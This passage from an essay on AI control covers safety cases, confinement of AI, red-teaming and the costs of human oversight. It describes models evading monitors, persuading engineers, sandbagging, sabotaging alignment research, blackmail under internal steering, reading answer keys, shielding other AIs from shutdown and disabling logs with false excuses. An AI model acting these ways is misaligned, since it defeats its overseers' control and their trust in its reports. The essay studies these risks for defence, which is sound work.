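Suppose the company is 90% confident in the test result and in each of these three points. If the argument requires all four, the company's confidence that they all hold can be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. If one of them is false, the agent might still do no harm, but the safety case would no longer show why. Running another 300 trials would not raise the company's confidence in the other three points.

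A safety case also goes out of date, so a thorough one lists the changes that would require a new test, such as a stronger model, a new permission for the agent or the loss of two reviewers.

In September 2026, after the summer's security incidents, OpenAI proposed something similar for its own training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that making such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new levels of capability bring unexpected behaviour.

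Under the guidelines reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds", presumably levels at which work must stop. They should use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandboxes and surrounding systems, after analysing whether this is safe. That would help keep the red team as strong as the model. Developers should also have records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and live monitoring that can pause a run before harm occurs.

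IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. This prevents a dangerous run from continuing just because an engineer is asleep or distracted.

Mowshowitz welcomes the list, but in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he writes that following all of it would still not give him a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on lists, and a developer can indeed complete every item without showing that the items together rule out serious harm. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That would suit a control evaluation, because failed attempts are the best evidence a company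 gets of what its model is trying to do.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. However, the September guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. The payments company would still have to make its own case for letting an agent issue refunds, using a red team that attacked the company's own permissions and five reviewers.

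## Where the adversarial assumption stops helping

The payments company's red team may match its current agent but not next year's. The company could look for more skilled attackers, but none it trusts could match a superintelligence, a system much better than the best people at almost every intellectual task.

### Sealed or useful

Long before today's language models existed, philosophers asked whether people could confine an adversarial AI. One proposal was to run it inside a simulated world with no way out and watch how it behaved before deciding whether to trust it. A perfectly sealed world would be pointless because nobody could observe it. Any observation lets information out, and what the watchers learn can change what they do. People would also have to keep information about themselves out of the simulation, because a system that understood human psychology might behave in ways that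 led the watchers to release it, even without speaking to them. Language models fail this condition from the start because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

Even a superintelligence may be unable to escape through a narrow enough opening. Suppose a sealed system can give only ten yes-or-no answers. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and its owners could in principle decide how they would respond to each one and check that they could accept every result. Even if the system chose the worst set, the result would be one they had already accepted. They couldn't do this for 300-word messages, because there are too many possible messages to list.

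A more capable model therefore threatens some safeguards more than others. Reviewers and monitors have to recognise harm, so a cleverer model is more likely to get past them. A cap on daily refunds limits how much the agent can refund however clever it is, much as a one-time pad resists an enemy with unlimited computing power. But the cap works only if its software has no flaw and no engineer agrees to raise it, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at finding flaws and persuading engineers.

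*Option control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI's options depend on both its abilities and its environment, so people can restrict either. The essay calls it "worryingly plausible", though not fully obvious, that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent one. It concludes that ways of limiting an AI's options are worth studying even if its motives must also be right.

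### Buying time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the methods similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, people can limit an AI's abilities or give it goals that serve human interests, but they would have to do either before it became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful to correct. Bostrom regarded limits on ability as a temporary supplement to getting the goals right. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book, comments that such limits delay the problem without solving it, and that a less careful developer may overtake a careful one in the meantime.

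Defenders of security can accept all of this and still argue that security matters for the systems that come first. Those systems are closer to human ability, so a red team has a better chance of matching them. Developers could also use them, with security measures in place, to help with alignment research.

For example, suppose that making a superintelligence safe would take five years of research at today's pace, and that present safeguards will be good enough for two more years. If guarded models double the pace of research, those two years yield four years' work, which is one year too few. A six-month pause in building stronger models would supply the missing year if the existing models kept doing safety research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly concludes that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. It also discusses the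 risks that restraint could help authoritarian governments gain ground, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could also build up during a pause and then reach a society that had not adapted to it.

The reply depends on several assumptions. Developers have to notice when a model outgrows their safeguards, which is difficult if models sometimes score lower on ability tests than they could. They then have to stop, or at least withdraw the model's more dangerous permissions, when the model is at its most useful. Rivals also have to refrain from building the stronger model.

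People also have to use the time well. If the guarded models do much of the alignment research, people must be able to tell good research from bad, including work that an untrusted model may have done badly on purpose. A flawed argument about how to align a superintelligence is probably much harder to detect than a missing refund, because nobody can test the conclusion until the superintelligence exists. In the example, if a third of the models' results were wrong and nobody could tell which third, the extra two years' worth of research might be of little use.

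### What the safeguards cost

Security also takes money and time, and organisations under pressure may cut it back long before any model can defeat it. If each of the payments company's 10,000 daily tasks saves it $3, the agent saves $30,000 a day. A reviewer costs $45 an hour, so a twenty-minute check costs $15. The hundred daily checks cost $1,500, or 5% of the savings. Checking every task would take 500 reviewers and cost $150,000 a day, five times what the agent saves.

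Human review also delays work. If tasks arrive evenly around the clock and reviewers work one eight-hour shift, two-thirds of the tasks that need approval arrive when nobody is on duty. Those tasks wait eight hours on average before anyone can look at them. False alarms add to the delay. A monitor that wrongly holds 2% of harmless tasks would hold about 200 a day, and even if the team did nothing but clear them, the queue would grow by 100 a day. After 20 days, 2,000 harmless tasks would be waiting. A manager could hire more reviewers, but making the monitor less sensitive would be quicker and cheaper.

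Developers face such delays too, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its long-task model.

The adversarial assumption doesn't tell the company how much to spend. To decide that, its engineers have to return to p, the chance of hostility in the earlier risk formula. Suppose five more reviewers would cost $375,000 a year and would cut a hostile model's chance of causing serious harm from 20% to 10%. If serious harm would cost the company $20 million, the expected saving is p × 10% × $20 million:

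| Chance that the model is hostile | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 |

Hiring the extra reviewers is worth the cost only if p is above about 19%. An engineer who puts p at 5% takes the danger seriously but, on these figures, should still oppose hiring them.

Her answer might change if she counted everybody's losses. Suppose customers and merchants would lose another $80 million, which the company would not have to repay. At a p of 5%, the reviewers would then prevent an expected $500,000 of harm a year, more than they cost, but only $100,000 of that harm would fall on the company. A company that counted only its own losses would not hire them, and one that hired them anyway would have higher costs than its rivals. The Singapore priorities make a similar point about real incidents, stating that researchers had predicted some prominent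 failures of the previous year and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but that market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them.

The best reply to the objection about cost is that many safeguards are cheap. An engineer might write a refund cap in a day, and withdrawing a permission the agent rarely uses costs almost nothing. These can be worthwhile even for someone who puts p at 0.1%. Security can also bring in business, since doubts about agents' reliability and security already discourage organisations from using them. But a cap can't replace expensive human judgment when the company needs to know what a software update does. If a safeguard would benefit everyone but no single company wants to pay for it, a rule requiring it of all companies would remove the disadvantage of being careful.

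Good oversight can also increase risk by making people willing to use systems they would otherwise avoid. The Singapore priorities warn of this in discussing methods that let less capable systems supervise more capable ones. Developers can use these methods to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. For example, if a better monitor halves the chance of harm per task and the payments company responds by giving its agent four times as many tasks, the total risk doubles. The company could set a limit on total risk, but that wouldn't help if its staff no longer understood how one AI was supervising another.

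### Whether precautions can wrong a model

A further objection is that people might wrong an AI system by treating it as an enemy. This depends partly on whether the system has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. No one has established whether any current system does.

Confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown are standard tools of oversight. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work by Robert Long and others that identified them as prima facie harms to a system with welfare. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues cite Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) among those who argue that safety and welfare may therefore conflict. Jhaveri and colleagues add that many safety tests deceive a model about its situation.

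A measure that appears harmful can still be justified. Governments quarantine travellers who may carry a dangerous disease, even though most turn out to be healthy. A measure that would harm a person may also harm an AI less, or not at all. Shutting down a model while keeping its files intact might be more like a long sleep than a death, and a model may have no interest in privacy that surveillance could violate. If there is a serious possibility that models have welfare, the company has a reason to choose the gentlest measure that works, such as pausing or slowing down a suspect model instead of deleting it.

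Some writers think people exaggerate the conflict between AI safety and AI welfare. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that there are tensions but argues that many of the best ways of protecting AI systems also protect people. It warns that focusing only on the tensions could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, one comment predicted that safety and welfare would tend to conflict. Another suggested pursuing welfare through safety, because people are unlikely to make sacrifices to grant AI systems rights unless people benefit too. It proposed giving AI systems contract and property rights, which might improve their welfare and reduce the risk to humanity. But these rights would also give a hostile system money and legal standing, so they fit poorly with an adversarial assumption.

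### Whether harsh treatment makes models less safe

Oversight that treats a model badly could make it behave worse, whether or not it feels anything. Jhaveri and colleagues study functional welfare, which they define as the welfare-like behaviour and dispositions that vary with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals. The definition doesn't require consciousness. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model showed more signs of frustration and broke rules more often. The rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training on the model's own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking.

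Jhaveri and colleagues also describe experiments in which other researchers directly altered a model's internal activity. Pushing it in a direction associated with desperation raised the rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%. In another experiment, pushing in a direction associated with pain raised the rate of harmful choices from at most 4% to between 25% and 75%, but pushing equally hard in one associated with fear had no such effect.

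These results show that internal states can affect how safely a model behaves, but the largest effects came from interventions that don't happen in ordinary use. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that naturally occurring states are weaker, and they call their Gemma results preliminary. They rejected the model's answers but did not test how it responds to logs, access limits or audits. Their findings are therefore a better argument against a monitor that wrongly rejects 200 tasks a day than against keeping records of what the agent does.

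They also suggest a gap in testing, because most tests use a fresh copy of a model with no history of failure in the conversation. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend also testing models after runs of success and failure. The payments company could check whether its agent respects permissions as well after ten rejected updates as it does at the start of the day.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an agent concerned for other AI systems might try to shield them from shutdown or surveillance if it counts these as harms. A monitor might then fail to report the model it is watching. No research has established that such concern leads to shielding in current models. The paper adds that cooperation between agents could also make them safer by preventing conflicts and neglected responsibilities.

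### Precautions without an accusation

Many countries require large companies to have an independent auditor check their accounts every year. Being audited doesn't mean a company is suspected of fraud, because the rule applies to all large companies, however they have behaved. The payments company could treat its agent the same way. It could require a second approval for every change to the fraud rules, whether the change came from the agent or a senior engineer, and review randomly chosen tasks without suggesting that any of them looked suspicious.

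Some philosophers hold that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, for example when someone believes a colleague is a thief because of his background. Even on that view, the adversarial assumption needn't wrong the model, because the company can adopt it without believing it. So staff should avoid talking about the model as a known enemy, because that would turn a precaution into a claim they can't support.

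The comparison with audits has limits. A company's directors know that they will face audits, can challenge the findings, and can usually expect a clean report if their accounts are in order. An AI system has not agreed to its treatment, and it may remain untrusted however well it behaves. Applying the same precautions to every system answers the complaint that they are an accusation, but they can still burden a trustworthy system, just as a two-week quarantine confines healthy travellers.

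Impartiality doesn't excuse lying to a model. An airport can tell its screeners that undercover tests will happen without saying when, and a developer could likewise tell a model truthfully that some of its tasks are tests. In a control evaluation, the developer doesn't need to deceive the attacking model. A developer also has a practical reason to prefer honest tests if it wants models to later believe its promises, such as a promise not to punish them for reporting their own mistakes.

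### What people still have to decide

A control evaluation can help estimate the chance of a $1 million loss, but it can't determine whether a 1% chance per year is acceptable. That depends on what the agent's work is worth, what the alternatives are, and who would bear the loss. The company could survive a week in which merchants didn't receive their money, but some of the merchants might not. So the people who gain from the agent shouldn't be the only ones who decide what risk is acceptable.

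People also have to interpret evidence that the rules didn't anticipate. Suppose the company has put the chance that the agent is hostile at 5%. The agent then switches off a log and gives a plausible technical reason in its record of the task. If a hostile model would be ten times as likely as a harmless one to do this, the chance rises to about 34%. But someone has to estimate that ratio, and an engineer who knows that the log often causes faults might choose two instead of ten, which would give only about 10%.

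The company must then decide whether to stop the agent for a week, which would cost $210,000 in lost savings. The decision depends on how likely a hostile model would be to do damage that week, and the managers have no way to test this. If a hostile model had a 20% chance of doing $20 million of damage over a year, spread evenly, the expected damage in the coming week would be about $27,000, and the company would keep the agent running. But a model that has just switched off a log may be about to act. If a hostile model had a 5% chance of doing the damage this week, the expected damage would be about $345,000, and the company should stop the agent.

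They can make the decision easier by agreeing in advance that certain events, such as a disabled log, will stop the agent automatically. They then only have to decide whether to restart it. Unlike the gatekeeper in the AI-box games, they can take several days and consult others without talking to the agent. But they may be under pressure from customers and from managers whose bonuses depend on the agent, and they may be reading an incident summary written by another AI system. At least one of them should read the original records, and those records should come from a computer that neither system can alter.
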